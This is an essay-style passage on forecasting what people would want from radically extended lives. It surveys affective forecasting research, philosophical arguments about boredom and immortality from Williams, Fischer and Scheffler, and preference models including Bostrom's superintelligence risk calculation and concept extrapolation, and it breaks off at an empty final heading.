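Researchers can check people's predictions of how they will feel at 70, though not at 200. Lacey, Smith and Ubel (2006), in *Hope I Die Before I Get Old*, compared two groups with average ages of 31 and 68. Participants rated their current happiness, then estimated their own and most other people's happiness at 30 and at 70. The older group was happier, yet both groups believed that the average person becomes less happy with age. Only the older group thought this decline applied to themselves, and they remembered or imagined a happier youth than the younger group reported.

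Comparing two generations leaves room for other explanations, such as a luckier upbringing. *Unmet Aspirations as an Explanation for the Age U-shape in Human Wellbeing* (2013) avoids this problem by matching 132,609 forecasts of life satisfaction with what the same people later reported. Young adults wrongly expected to become more satisfied. At 21, people overestimated their future satisfaction by 9.8%, while at 68 they underestimated it by 4.5%. Studies of this kind typically ask how satisfied people think they will be "five years from now", according to *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being*. Errors of this size are tolerable for most purposes, but these people were predicting only five years ahead and had parents and neighbours who had already lived through the same ages.

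Skirbekk and colleagues asked people in Norway whether various misfortunes would make them want a shorter life. Some of the sample already had those misfortunes, which allows a different check. The last column compares people of similar age and sex with and without each misfortune.

| Misfortune | Share of people who said it would make them want a shorter life | Difference in desired lifespan among people who had it |
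|---|---|---|
| Chronic pain | 85% | 1.3 years shorter |
| Loneliness | 66% | 1.0 year shorter (not significant) |
| Death of a spouse | 62% | 0.4 years longer (not significant) |

Most married people thought they would want to die sooner if their husband or wife died, but widowed people wanted to live about as long as married ones. Married people seem to have misjudged the effect of bereavement, though perhaps by less than this large gap suggests. Someone who answered "somewhat shorter" might have had only a year in mind. The study counted back or joint pain as chronic pain, and more than half of the sample had it, but people imagining chronic pain probably think of something worse. Only 14% of the people invited were in the analysis, and those who had lost the will to live may not have taken part.

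Research on disability shows a similar pattern. In a 1994 study by Gerhart and colleagues, 18% of emergency-care staff thought they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of people who had such an injury said they were glad to be alive. In a German trial, *Measuring patients’ medical treatment preferences in advance care planning*, more than 60% of patients called life with each of several serious health limitations barely livable or not livable at all, but only 2.5% said that about their own current health. The trial did not follow patients into the conditions they had imagined, so it doesn't show that they were wrong.

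People may misjudge life with a disability because they think about what they would lose and forget the meals, friends and television that would stay the same. They also underestimate how well they would adapt. Part of the difference could come from the rating scale, since a person who has been very ill may mean something else by "good". However much each of these contributes, we have reason to discount confident predictions that outliving one's friends would make a long life unbearable. But people adapt to pleasant things too, so we can't correct every prediction by assuming people would be happier than they expect. Someone who looks forward to a century of travel may be overestimating how much they would enjoy the ninth decade.

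### Predicting one's own values

Predicting what people will care about is different from predicting how happy they will be. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared the predictions of 30-year-olds, for example, with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both described the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion, because people seem to think they have become the person they will remain. The illusion also led people to overpay for future chances to enjoy what they currently like.

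If the illusion is real, Ruth would be too sure, when deciding about the peat-bog trust, that she will still care about bogs at 70. Her mistake could grow with every decade after that.

Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on memory. People who exaggerate how much they have changed would produce the same gap even if everybody's predictions were right. Comparing ratings can also hide changes that people expect. Suppose Ruth rates her interest in bogs at 7 out of 10 and thinks it equally likely to be 5 or 9 in ten years. Her best single guess is 7, the same as now, although she is certain that her interest will change. A researcher who subtracts one rating from the other would conclude that she expects no change. Quoidbach and colleagues also asked people directly how much they expected to change, which helps, but people may not all understand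 the question in the same way.

Harris and Busseri avoided the problem with memory by using a study that questioned the same American adults three times, about nine years apart. They compared people's forecasts of their life satisfaction with the ratings they later gave. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) summarises the result: most people were accurate or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) pointed out in reply that their own study had not covered life satisfaction.

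Both sides could be right. Satisfaction tends to return to its usual level, so people who expect a big rise or fall will often be wrong. Tastes and values have no obvious level to return to, so people might overestimate how much their happiness will change but underestimate how much their tastes and values will. To test this, researchers would have to record people's values and their predictions about them, then measure the same values a decade later.

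### Predicting what somebody else would want

If Ruth can't predict what she will want, her daughter might do better. Hospitals often depend on such guesses when patients are too ill to speak and a relative has to decide for them.

In a 1998 study, Tsevat and colleagues asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 or older how many months in excellent health would be worth as much to them as a year in their current health. This method is called the time trade-off, and the score is the number of months divided by 12. The average answer was 9.7 months, a score of 0.81, and more than two thirds of the patients would give up at most one month. The researchers also asked surrogates, the relatives and others who would decide on a patient's behalf, to predict the patient's answer. Their predictions were too low by only 0.05 on average, or about two and a half weeks, but one surrogate in five was too low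 by at least three months. A year later, the surviving patients were slightly less willing to trade time for health than before.

In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68% of the time. Random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve the surrogates' accuracy. Researchers have since tried to do better with machine predictions.

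These percentages measure how often the surrogate gives the same answer as the patient, and in most of the studies the patient was also imagining the illness. If a daughter's answers about life at 250 matched Ruth's perfectly, they would also repeat any mistakes in Ruth's answers.

### When a poor forecast still deserves respect

Suppose Ruth turns down a life-extending treatment because she thinks 90 years are enough. A psychologist shows her the studies of widowhood and disability and tells her that she would probably be glad to be alive at 120. She may still refuse, and most doctors would accept her decision, because patients have the right to decide what happens to their own bodies even if they predict their future feelings badly.

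The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1993 that people have an interest in their whole life going as they think it should. On this view, doctors should follow a person's earlier refusal of treatment even if that person now has dementia and seems content. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this sacrifices the current patient to the wishes of someone who no longer exists in the same form. Ruth's refusal is an easier case because it reflects what she wants now.

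But respecting the refusal doesn't make it evidence. A government could not cite it to show that people of 120 will be miserable. Nor could it deny treatment to the 38% who told Pew they wanted it because 56% did not, since a wish has this kind of authority only over the life of the person who has it.

### Writing better questions

A useful question has to describe the longer life, because people otherwise fill in the details themselves. It should specify their physical and mental health, who else would be alive, and whether they could choose to die sooner. Some of Tausen and colleagues' participants would not give a number without knowing whether the people they loved would be there. A person who is curious about the next century might still answer no to "Would you like to live to 200?" for fear of having to live that long.

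One version of the question might read, "A safe treatment would keep you as fit as a healthy 40-year-old. Your family and friends could have it too, and you could stop at any time. Would you take it for the next ten years?"

Researchers can measure what people assume by including or omitting each of these three promises, which makes eight versions of the question. If 1,000 people each receive one version at random, about 500 will hear any given promise and 500 won't, which is enough to detect a difference of roughly six percentage points. Researchers could easily detect the 17-point effect of guaranteeing health, and could also see whether company or the right to stop matters as much. Respondents may not believe the promises, so it helps to ask them afterwards what they pictured.

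People find it hard to say how long they would want to live. *Asking the Right Question* (Fight Aging!, 2017) describes an interview study in which fewer than half of those who wanted a longer life gave a specific length. It is easier to ask in steps, first whether they would take another ten years, then whether they would take ten more if they were still well and had company. When somebody stops, the interviewer can ask why. If a person stops at 110 because "everyone I know will be gone", we can apply that reason to other cases, but we would learn very little from the number alone.

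When a survey asks people about a longer life one decade at a time, the chances of a yes at each step have to be multiplied together. Suppose a 60-year-old would have a 95% chance of wanting another decade each time they were asked. Reaching 200 takes 14 such decisions, and the chance of saying yes to all of them is 0.95^14, or about 49%. That person could truthfully tell a pollster at every stage that they would almost certainly want another decade, and still be slightly more likely than not to stop before 200.

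Researchers can check only what people say they would want in the next few decades, by putting the same question to the same people again at 70 and 80. They should keep the original answers, since people's memories of what they used to want are unreliable, and ask participants to predict their next answer. After twenty years the study would show how much people's wishes had changed, which reasons had lasted, and who had predicted the changes.

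## Checking the arguments that a very long life would lose its value

Surveys that follow people for decades won't include anyone aged 300 for a very long time. Some philosophers have tried to work out sooner whether a very long life would lose its value, by reasoning about what a character or a value is. If their arguments worked, we could know without waiting that Ruth will have had enough of life by 400. But most of these arguments include at least one premise about how human minds would behave over centuries, and that premise needs evidence like any other forecast.

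### Running out of reasons to live

The best-known argument comes from Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973). Its example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who takes an elixir that halts ageing. She is 342, has spent 300 years at a biological age of 42, and finds everything joyless. She stops taking the elixir and dies.

Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would end up like her. He started from what he called categorical desires, which give people a reason to go on living. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, contrasts them with the desire for dental treatment, which people want only if they are going to be alive anyway. Ruth's wish to restore peat bogs, however, may well give her a reason to want another decade of life.

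Tanyi and Karlander (2013), in *Immortal Curiosity*, reconstruct the argument as a dilemma. In premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People have reason to go on living only while they have categorical desires.
2. A person's character consists of these desires, and it makes only a finite range of experiences worthwhile for them.
3. If the character stays the same, a long enough life will exhaust that range and end in boredom.
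4. If the character changes enough to supply new desires, the later life is not one that the present person has reason to want.
5. So nobody has reason to want a long enough life.

The claim that a fixed character runs out of worthwhile experiences is a forecast without a date. A finite range of such experiences might last 150 years or 50,000. Williams's figure of about 300 years comes from a play. In a passage that Tsuruta quotes in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, the play's heroine puts the limit lower, at perhaps 130.

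If she were right, most 100-year-olds should be close to running out of goals. Many centenarians still have goals, which is decent evidence against that, but almost no evidence about whether there is a limit at 300.

### How long a supply of projects would last

A rough calculation shows what the forecast depends on. Suppose a 20-year-old has 20 possible projects that suit their character and could absorb them, such as learning the cello or restoring a bog. They pursue one at a time, lose interest in each after ten years, and never return to an old one. If they find no new projects, they finish the last one at 220.

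Now let new absorbing projects appear at a steady rate of $r$ per year. With $N$ projects at the start and $L$ years spent on each, the supply lasts

$$T = \frac{NL}{1 - rL}$$

years, provided that $rL$ is less than 1. If it is 1 or more, new projects arrive at least as fast as the person finishes old ones.

| A new absorbing project appears | Age when the supply runs out |
|---|---|
| Never | 220 |
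| Every 40 years | 287 |
| Every 20 years | 420 |
| Every 12.5 years | 1,020 |
| Every 11 years | 2,220 |
| Every 10 years or more often | Never |

Doubling the number of projects at the start only doubles the time they last. But if a new project appears every 10 years instead of every 12.5, projects that would have run out after about 1,000 years never run out. On these assumptions, Elina Makropulos would run out of projects at 342 if she found a new one about every 26 years. Ruth, who will live to 460, needs a new one about every 18 years to avoid running out before then.

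We can learn little from ordinary lives about which row is right. By 90, a person has finished seven projects and has 13 left if nothing new ever appears, or 20 left if a new one appears every decade. They are not bored in either case, so a survey of 90-year-olds would not distinguish the two. Researchers could try to measure the rate at which new projects appear by asking people at 40 what might absorb them, then checking at 70 how many of their current interests were on the list. Someone born in 1930 who fell in love with home computers at 55 could not have listed them at 20. But even a good estimate might not hold for centuries, because the rate might fall as a person finds that new things resemble old ones.

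Several replies to Williams amount to claims about this rate. Tanyi and Karlander discuss Jeremy Wisnewski's example of a man who wants to be the best living musician and masters every instrument, though somebody may always invent another. Their own reply relies on curiosity, especially the wish to see what happens next in the world, which no amount of knowledge could fully satisfy. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) adds love, friendship and self-improvement to the desires that may be inexhaustible.

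These examples make it plausible that there will always be something left to do, but they don't show that a person of 600 would still care about doing it. Physicists sometimes lose interest in physics at 50, even though many questions in the field are still open.

### Repeated pleasures and two kinds of boredom

John Martin Fischer, the best-known critic of Williams's argument, doubts that people need a supply of new things. He calls some pleasures self-exhausting because having them once is enough, such as climbing a famous mountain just to have done it. Others, such as good meals, music and sex, are repeatable. *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality* (Oskam and Buben, 2026) summarizes his view that repeatable pleasures need not lose their appeal if people space them out and mix them with others.

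That is also a forecast. People of 80 still enjoy their dinner, so the pleasure doesn't fade fast, but habituation too slow to notice in an ordinary life could still spoil it over centuries.

Tanyi and Karlander argue instead that future pleasures can't give a person a reason, on Williams's terms, to want a later life, because those pleasures don't connect that life with what the person cares about now. This objection matters less for predicting whether a 300-year-old would want to continue, since people can want more life for reasons Williams might not have accepted. One of the Portuguese centenarians wanted more life partly to see the spring weather.

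In *Immortality without boredom*, Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009) question whether repetition would make people tired of life. They distinguish situational boredom, which people feel when a particular experience becomes tedious, from habitual boredom, which is disaffection with life in general. A piano teacher may be sick of one beginners' waltz and still look forward to next year. Williams's conclusion requires habitual boredom, but repetition may produce only situational boredom.

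Tanyi and Karlander reply that situational boredom is also unpleasant, and so counts against a longer life. They add that boredom mattered to Williams chiefly as a response to an impoverished existence, "almost perceptual in character". On this reading, a contented 300-year-old who had achieved everything might still be leading a poor life, and measuring boredom could not settle the question. But researchers could test the claim that repetition makes people tired of life by following people who do the same work for forty years and comparing them with people of similar income and health whose work keeps changing. If the people in monotonous jobs were more bored at work but no more tired of life, Bortolotti and Nagasawa's distinction would have some support, at least over forty years.

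People may also differ in how easily they get bored. Greene reports that the philosopher Thomas Nagel could not imagine tiring of life and wondered whether Williams was "more easily bored than I". A. W. Moore suspected that people take sides in this debate according to temperament. If so, no single answer would be right for everybody, and a preference model would need to measure how easily each person gets bored.

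Greene also argues that boredom could never be inevitable, because it depends on the state of the brain, which medicine can change. Patients who recover from depression by taking drugs remain the same people. The argument seems right, but it leaves open how people would feel without treatment. It also raises again the difficulty with people who choose their own values, since somebody whose interest in life comes from a pill may be satisfied with almost any life.

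### What forgetting would do

Boredom with a repeated experience depends on remembering it. Greene points out that a restaurant meal can seem fresh and exciting to someone who has forgotten eating the same meal at the same table. A longer life does not imply a better memory, although Williams described a world of people who live indefinitely as "learning nothing and forgetting nothing". In the long life Greene prefers, people would have memories like ours, fairly accurate for recent years and gradually fainter for earlier ones.

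In the calculation above, fading memory could make up for a complete lack of new projects. Someone who rotates through 20 ten-year projects returns to each one 190 years after finishing it. If a project becomes fresh again in that time, the person never runs out of fresh projects.

But people often keep a skill after forgetting how they learned it. A cellist who takes up the instrument again after 190 years might remember no concerts and still not be a beginner, so the excitement of learning might not come back. Researchers could test part of this now by giving people novels they last read forty years ago, or lessons in a language they have not spoken since school. If familiarity spoils the pleasure even for people who remember almost nothing, Greene's solution is weaker than it looks.

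Forgetting may also cost people their identity. If being the same person requires direct memory, Ruth at 400 would be somebody else, because she will probably not remember being 60. Greene prefers a looser rule, on which a chain of overlapping memories is enough. Ruth at 400 remembers being 300, and at 300 she remembered being 200. David Lewis took the stricter view and concluded that Methuselah, who lived for 969 years in the Bible, might have been many people whose lives overlapped. No experiment could show which rule is correct, but we can ask Ruth whether she cares what happens to a woman of 400 who has forgotten her.

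### Changing a little at a time

Williams's other option was a life in which the person's character changes. His objection to it seems strongest for sudden changes, and critics reply that people change gradually. 1000-Word Philosophy compares a person facing a very long life with a toddler, who has reason to grow up even though the adult will want things that mean nothing to a toddler. *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality* (Ferrero, 2015) describes a horizon around each moment of life, within which people try to make their plans and commitments fit together. The horizon moves as they age. Ruth's horizon at 60 overlaps with her horizon at 80, though perhaps not with the one at 250, and she never reaches a point where her plans give her reason to stop.

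Tanyi and Karlander defend Williams here by drawing on his later work. They argue that new desires count only if a person could reach them by sound reasoning from the desires they already have, which rules out desires produced by brain surgery or religious conversion. Williams also believed in practical necessities, things people find they must or cannot do because of who they are. Ruth, for example, might find that she could not sell a bog to a peat company at any price. If everyone has necessities like this, no one's character can keep changing without limit.

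How much of a person's character lasts is an empirical question, but ordinary lives are too short to settle it. Suppose Ruth keeps 90% of her commitments over ten years. On one theory, she could lose any of them, and she keeps 90% of what remains each decade. On another, 20% are permanent and she keeps 87.5% of the rest each decade, which also comes to 90% over the first ten years. After fifty years, the theories predict that she will have 59% and 61% of her original commitments, a difference that few studies could detect. After 400 years, they predict 1.5% and 20%.

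Even if we knew the exact figure, we would not know whether Ruth has reason to want the later life. That depends on how much weight her present values should get relative to those of her later selves.

### Whether values need a shortage of time

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) contains a different argument, which doesn't mention running out of things to do. Ferrero quotes it at length, and its main steps are these:

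1. People learn what they value by setting priorities under limits.
2. The most basic limit is time, because everybody dies.
3. Someone who could not die would have no such limit, and ideas such as loss, danger and safety would lose much of their meaning.
4. So an immortal life would lack values like ours.

The philosopher Richard Wollheim had made a similar point about choice. He said that people who live forever would decide when to do something rather than whether to do it, so weather reports would become immensely important.

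Scheffler's third step is partly a forecast about how people would think if they didn't die. Small children provide some evidence against it. Niko Kolodny observed, in a reply that Greene quotes, that they care intensely about their parents' attention and about learning new skills while having little grasp of their own mortality. So people can evidently value things without thinking about death. But children are mortal, and they have learned most of what they know from adults who know about death, so their case doesn't show what a society of immortals would value.

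Other limits would remain. Ferrero notes that people suffer from pain and betrayal no matter how long they will live, and that choosing one path often closes others for good. A father who misses his daughter's first steps can't see them later, even if both live forever. Greene adds that immortals might prefer to have good things sooner rather than later. If they cared nothing about events more than 1,000 years away, they would weigh their choices much as a person with 1,000 years left would.

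Scheffler could reply that these immortals would only feel as if things mattered. If he means that a shortage of time makes it appropriate to value things, and not just psychologically possible, no observation of children or immortals could refute him.

### Three hundred years, a thousand years and forever

Most of Scheffler's argument doesn't apply to radical longevity. Oskam and Buben point to a footnote in which he assumes that a person either actually dies or necessarily lives forever. Under that assumption, someone who dies at 300 or 1,000 counts as mortal. So does a person who never ages but has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a fatal accident each year. That person would live about 5,000 years on average and would still have reasons to take precautions against accidents.

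Scheffler also argues that a life needs stages and an ending to give it shape. A life of 1,000 years would have both, although middle age might last 600 years and today's ideas about how to spend it would be little help. Oskam and Buben doubt that death completes a life even now. They borrow Sophie-Grace Chappell's comparison of a life to a rope whose strands are overlapping projects, and describe death as cutting the rope while several strands are still running.

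A weaker claim about scarcity still applies to very long lives. According to the Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox*, Scheffler holds that values depend on a moderate scarcity of time. If so, people with 900 years left might feel less urgency than people with 40. The experiments on socioemotional selectivity theory give this some support, since imagining 20 extra years changed whom older people wanted to see. But those people still had preferences, and nobody has found a length of life at which preferences start to disappear.

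Williams's argument holds up better when the life is finite, because a life can be too long without being endless. But new projects then have to keep pace only until the life ends, so the argument depends on how often they appear. If one appears every 20 years, the person in the calculation still has plenty to do at 300 but runs out long before 1,000. If one appears every 12.5 years, the person has just about enough to do for either lifespan.

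In *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, August Gorman accepts that some people might escape boredom by finding endless projects or by forgetting old ones, but objects that this depends on traits people can't yet assess in themselves. In a related article, Gorman concludes that nobody has good reason to bet on having these traits. This is a serious objection to choosing, once and for all, to live forever, but it has much less force against what Tanyi and Karlander call serial immortality, in which people decide at regular intervals whether to continue. Each time, they need to predict only the next stretch of life, and they can draw on their experience of all the earlier ones. Elina Makropulos had this choice and used it when she stopped taking the elixir.

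## Building a model that predicts outside its data

A person who decides every ten years whether to go on living needs to predict only the next ten. Someone drafting a pension law for people who may live to 300, or a trust that nobody can ever undo, needs a model to predict much further ahead.

Models that agree on every observed life can disagree about longer ones, as the two rules about friendship do, so any such model needs an assumption that connects observed lives to longer ones. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), a mathematical paper, shows that data that vary in only some respects can still reveal the effects of those respects, apart from the choice of scale. Researchers can therefore hope to learn how health and time left affect people's goals, even without data on a second century of life.

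Four kinds of preference model are available, and each relies on a different assumption.

| Kind of model | What it assumes beyond the data |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | The trend keeps its shape |
| Utility function | One formula gives the right value for a life of any length |
| Reasoning from known values to new ones | People keep their basic ends and judge new things by how well they serve them |
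| Extending concepts | When the usual features of a concept come apart, people can say which ones they cared about |

### Fitted curves

Suppose researchers score people's interest in novelty from 0 to 100, and find averages of 60 at age 30, 50 at age 60 and 45 at age 90. A parabola fits all three averages exactly. So does a curve that falls toward 40, halving the remaining gap every thirty years. A straight line can come within two points of each average, which is well within the error of most surveys.

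At age 105, the straight line, the flattening curve and the parabola all predict between 40 and 45. At 300, they predict −8, 40 and 150, respectively. Fitted curves are therefore reasonable just past the edge of the data but nearly useless far beyond it.

Scores can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, which rules out the line and the parabola at age 300. But a curve that levels off at a score of 30 also comes within two points of every average. To choose between 30 and 40, researchers would have to know why interest falls. If people lose interest because they become ill, for example, a healthy 300-year-old might still score 60.

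### Putting a value on extra years

A utility function gives every outcome a number, and people who follow one choose the option with the highest number on average. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) applies this method to very long lives. He asks how much risk people alive today should accept to get superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities and might cure ageing or kill everyone.

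Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives 1,400 more years on average. If $x$ is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below 97%.

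This calculation counts the thousandth extra year as much as the first. The answer changes if later years count for less. For simplicity, the following table treats 40 and 1,400 years as exact lifespans rather than averages.

| Value of $T$ more years | Highest acceptable risk of death |
|---|---|
| $T$ | 97% |
| $T^{0.74}$ | 93% |
| $\sqrt{T}$ | 83% |
| $T$ up to 60 years, and nothing for any year after that | 33% |

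The last row would suit a 30-year-old who wants to live to about 90, which is close to the average answer in Pew's survey. It gives the same value as the first row to every life of up to 60 more years, so researchers could watch thousands of 30-year-olds choose between treatments offering 10, 30 or 50 more years without learning which row describes them. Yet someone described by the first row would accept a 90% risk of death for the longer life, while someone described by the last would refuse a 40% risk.

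The 33% also depends on treating lifespans as exact. If people face the same risk of death every year, as Bostrom assumes, the figure rises to 47%, because many people with 40 years left on average would die long before using their 60 valuable years.

Bostrom's own models use less curvature than the square root. Health economics studies of how people value length of life typically give exponents between 0.65 and 0.85, and he uses 0.74 as the middle value. An exponential function can also fit such data, though usually less well. Bostrom found that the two functions led to broadly similar recommendations, but that those from the exponential function could be much more cautious when the life on offer was very good and the future was only lightly discounted. Such differences are to be expected when curves fitted to ordinary lifespans are extended far beyond them.

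Discounting changes the result more than curvature does. Bostrom considers people who care 1.5%, 3% or 5% less about each further year simply because it comes later. At 3%, his formulas make the 1,400-year prospect worth about 33 years and the 40-year prospect about 18. In a choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk then falls to 44%. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the acceptable risk rises to 72%, and adding his middle curvature lowers it to 61%.

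Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch superintelligence, assuming that waiting makes it safer but lets people die of other causes in the meantime. Curvature lengthens the best delay. Discounting does too, unless life after the launch would be so much better that impatient people want it sooner. Long delays are best only if the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years once the technology exists.

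The cap in the last row of the table resembles what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that years beyond about seventy add little to a person's life. He replies that people who hold this view may be confusing old age with the illness, loneliness and bleak prospects that now come with it. This is plausible, since poor health seems to explain much of the dissatisfaction among very old people. But his reply answers only one argument for a cap, because a person in perfect health could still feel they had done what they wanted to do.

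Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts well-being and mostly ignores what people prefer. Bostrom considers people's concern for living relatives, which he thinks roughly cancels out between old and young, but leaves out concern for people not yet born. Haggstrom expects that if researchers asked ordinary people what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, most would dismiss the question instead of answering 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky heart surgery, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and Haggstrom thinks nobody should take such a risk without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

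Bostrom presents his analysis as one perspective among several and says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Its main weakness as a model of what people value is that it gives every year after the launch the same quality. It omits boredom, forgetting and changes in values, which might make the 900th year very different from the 50th. It also omits outcomes worse than death. The model can produce a number for a life of 1,400 years only by assuming answers to the questions that make such lives hard to predict.

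### Reasoning from old ends to new means

A utility function also leaves out why people want things. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination because she wants to stay well. A utility function can represent her preferences for being vaccinated and for being well, but not that she wants the first for the sake of the second. A program that learned from her choices might treat vaccinations as something she values for their own sake, and keep offering them to her after she had become immune.

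A similar mistake is easy to make about long lives. Many people stop working at around 65, and a program that recorded only this choice might predict that people who live to 460 will also want to stop at 65. But if people today stop because their backs hurt or because they want to travel while they still can, the prediction fails for a healthy person with centuries left.

De Font-Reaulx proposes to calculate the value of a new outcome $o$ from the outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that a person already cares about:

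$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is how much the person values $o$ for its own sake. The impact on each $x$ is the change that $o$ makes to the chance of $x$, multiplied by how much the person prefers having $x$ to not having it:

$$\text{Impact}(o, x) = \big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)\big]\,\big[V(x) - V(\neg x)\big]$$

If Miriam values staying well 100 points more than having flu, and believes the vaccine raises her chance of staying well from 90% to 96%, vaccination is worth 6 points to her. Vaccination is worth nothing to her if she is already immune.

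The same method can predict what Ruth would think of something she has no use for at 60, such as a detailed record of her whole life. At 60 she remembers most of what matters to her, but by 300 she will probably have forgotten most of her first century, so the record would make more difference. Suppose the chore of keeping it is worth minus 3 points to her at either age, and that having the record changes the chances of three other things by the following percentage points.

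| What Ruth cares about | How much she cares | Change at 60 | Change at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping up old friendships | 50 | +5 | +20 |
| Not repeating old mistakes | 40 | +5 | +20 |
| Letting old griefs fade | 30 | −10 | −30 |

At 60 the record is worth 2.5 + 2 − 3 − 3 = −1.5, so she doesn't bother with it. At 300 it is worth 10 + 8 − 9 − 3 = 6, so she would want it. The method predicts this change in what she wants even though her basic values are the same at both ages.

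The probabilities in this example are invented. Real ones would need evidence about memory at great ages and would have to describe the record's effects. People who keep diaries may have lasting friendships because they are conscientious, in which case a diary would do little for anyone else's friendships. De Font-Reaulx adjusts the formula to count only causal effects. A forecaster must also avoid counting a benefit twice, which could happen here if Ruth valued her old friends partly because they stop her from repeating mistakes.

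The method works well when a new outcome matters to people because it affects a goal they already have. This is how we know that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, and that people would want to avoid a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

But if Ruth came to care twice as much about letting old griefs fade, the record would be worth −3 at 300 and the prediction would be wrong. She might also begin to treasure the record for its own sake, as the last trace of people nobody else remembers. The formula has a term for this, $r(o)$, but no way to predict its value. De Font-Reaulx's method therefore shows how people would respond to a longer life if their ends stayed fixed, but we need other evidence to tell whether those ends would change.

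### When the features of a concept come apart

Even if Ruth's ends stay the same, the words we use to describe them may stop fitting her life. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the word "death". Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. A stopped heart nearly always came with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, so no one needed to say which of these mattered. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and start it again. A robot police officer that used the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

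Franklin and colleagues argue that almost all concepts outside mathematics are bundles of features that usually occur together. They call it model splintering when the features separate and the old label no longer fits. Concept extrapolation extends the concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

Programs that learn from examples often pick the wrong feature. Franklin and colleagues describe one that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to recognise the drain that doctors insert to treat them. In another case, researchers trained a program on a video game whose prize was a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the program tended to ignore it and run to the right.

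Many concepts combine things that coincide in a life of today's length but would separate in a much longer one. If a woman had one child at 30 and another at 180, the two would belong to the same generation of the family but be born 150 years apart. Couples who marry "until death do us part" now promise to stay together for life, to share perhaps half a century, and not to leave when the other becomes frail. A couple who marry at 30 and die at 85 can keep all these promises by staying together for 55 years. If they live to 460, staying together for life means 430 years, but they will have shared half a century by the time they are 80.

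In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong describes how a program could handle such cases. When it detects that features that used to occur together no longer do, it produces several candidate extensions of the old concept, and people can help choose between them. Sometimes only one candidate is sensible; for example, a car painted a new colour is still a car. In other cases several are, as with the old idea of heat, which led both to temperature as physicists define it and to the study of how warmth feels.

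There are an enormous number of candidates, but Armstrong found that new observations help to narrow them down. In his example, a program learns from pictures of a zero above another zero, labelled "zero", and a one above another one, labelled "one". The label could refer to the upper digit, the lower digit or any of hundreds of curves within them. If the program is then given many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it can identify the upper and lower digits as separate features. It still can't determine which digit the label refers to, so somebody has to decide.

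Like those mixed pictures, the first healthy 130-year-olds could show which features of old age separate. But we can already guess some of the separations and ask people about them. Retirement now combines at least four things that people may value: a reward for long work, relief for the frail, free time near the end of life, and making room for the young. Suppose two healthy women each have a job that a younger person wants. One is 70, has worked for 45 years and has 390 years left. The other is 450, has worked for only 10 years and has 10 years left. Should each be able to retire on a public pension?

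| What people may value in retirement | The 70-year-old | The 450-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for long work | Yes | No |
| Relief for the frail | No | No |
| Free time near the end of life | No | Yes |
| Making room for the young | Yes | Yes |

Each candidate implies a different pair of answers, so these two questions are enough to identify which one a person has in mind. Most people probably care about more than one, and further cases could show how much weight they give each. Their answers would show what people today think retirement is for, but people who had lived for 450 years might think differently.

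If people can't agree on one candidate, Armstrong suggests combining several cautiously, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one pension scheme scores 9 on the first candidate and 1 on the second, while another scores 5 on both. Adding the scores gives each scheme 10, but adding the logarithms favours the second scheme, because a very low score on any candidate counts heavily against it.

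Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that somebody might want a high bank balance only until a certain date and a low one after that. From then on, this reading of the person's wishes is the exact opposite of the ordinary reading, and no compromise can satisfy both. Armstrong replied that cautious combination is a placeholder, not a complete method. He would ignore sudden reversals unless something in the person's behaviour or preferences pointed to one.

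That reply works for bank balances but is less reassuring for long lives. "People want to go on living until they have had enough, and then want to stop" also describes a reversal. Some centenarians say they have reached that point, so a cautious forecaster can't dismiss the possibility as a logical trick.

Extending a concept can also go well. Armstrong's favourite example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the statement's writers did not intend. He sees a fairly straight line from one to the other, but such a line is easier to see afterwards, and other extensions of the same idea probably looked just as natural at the time.

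### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal values

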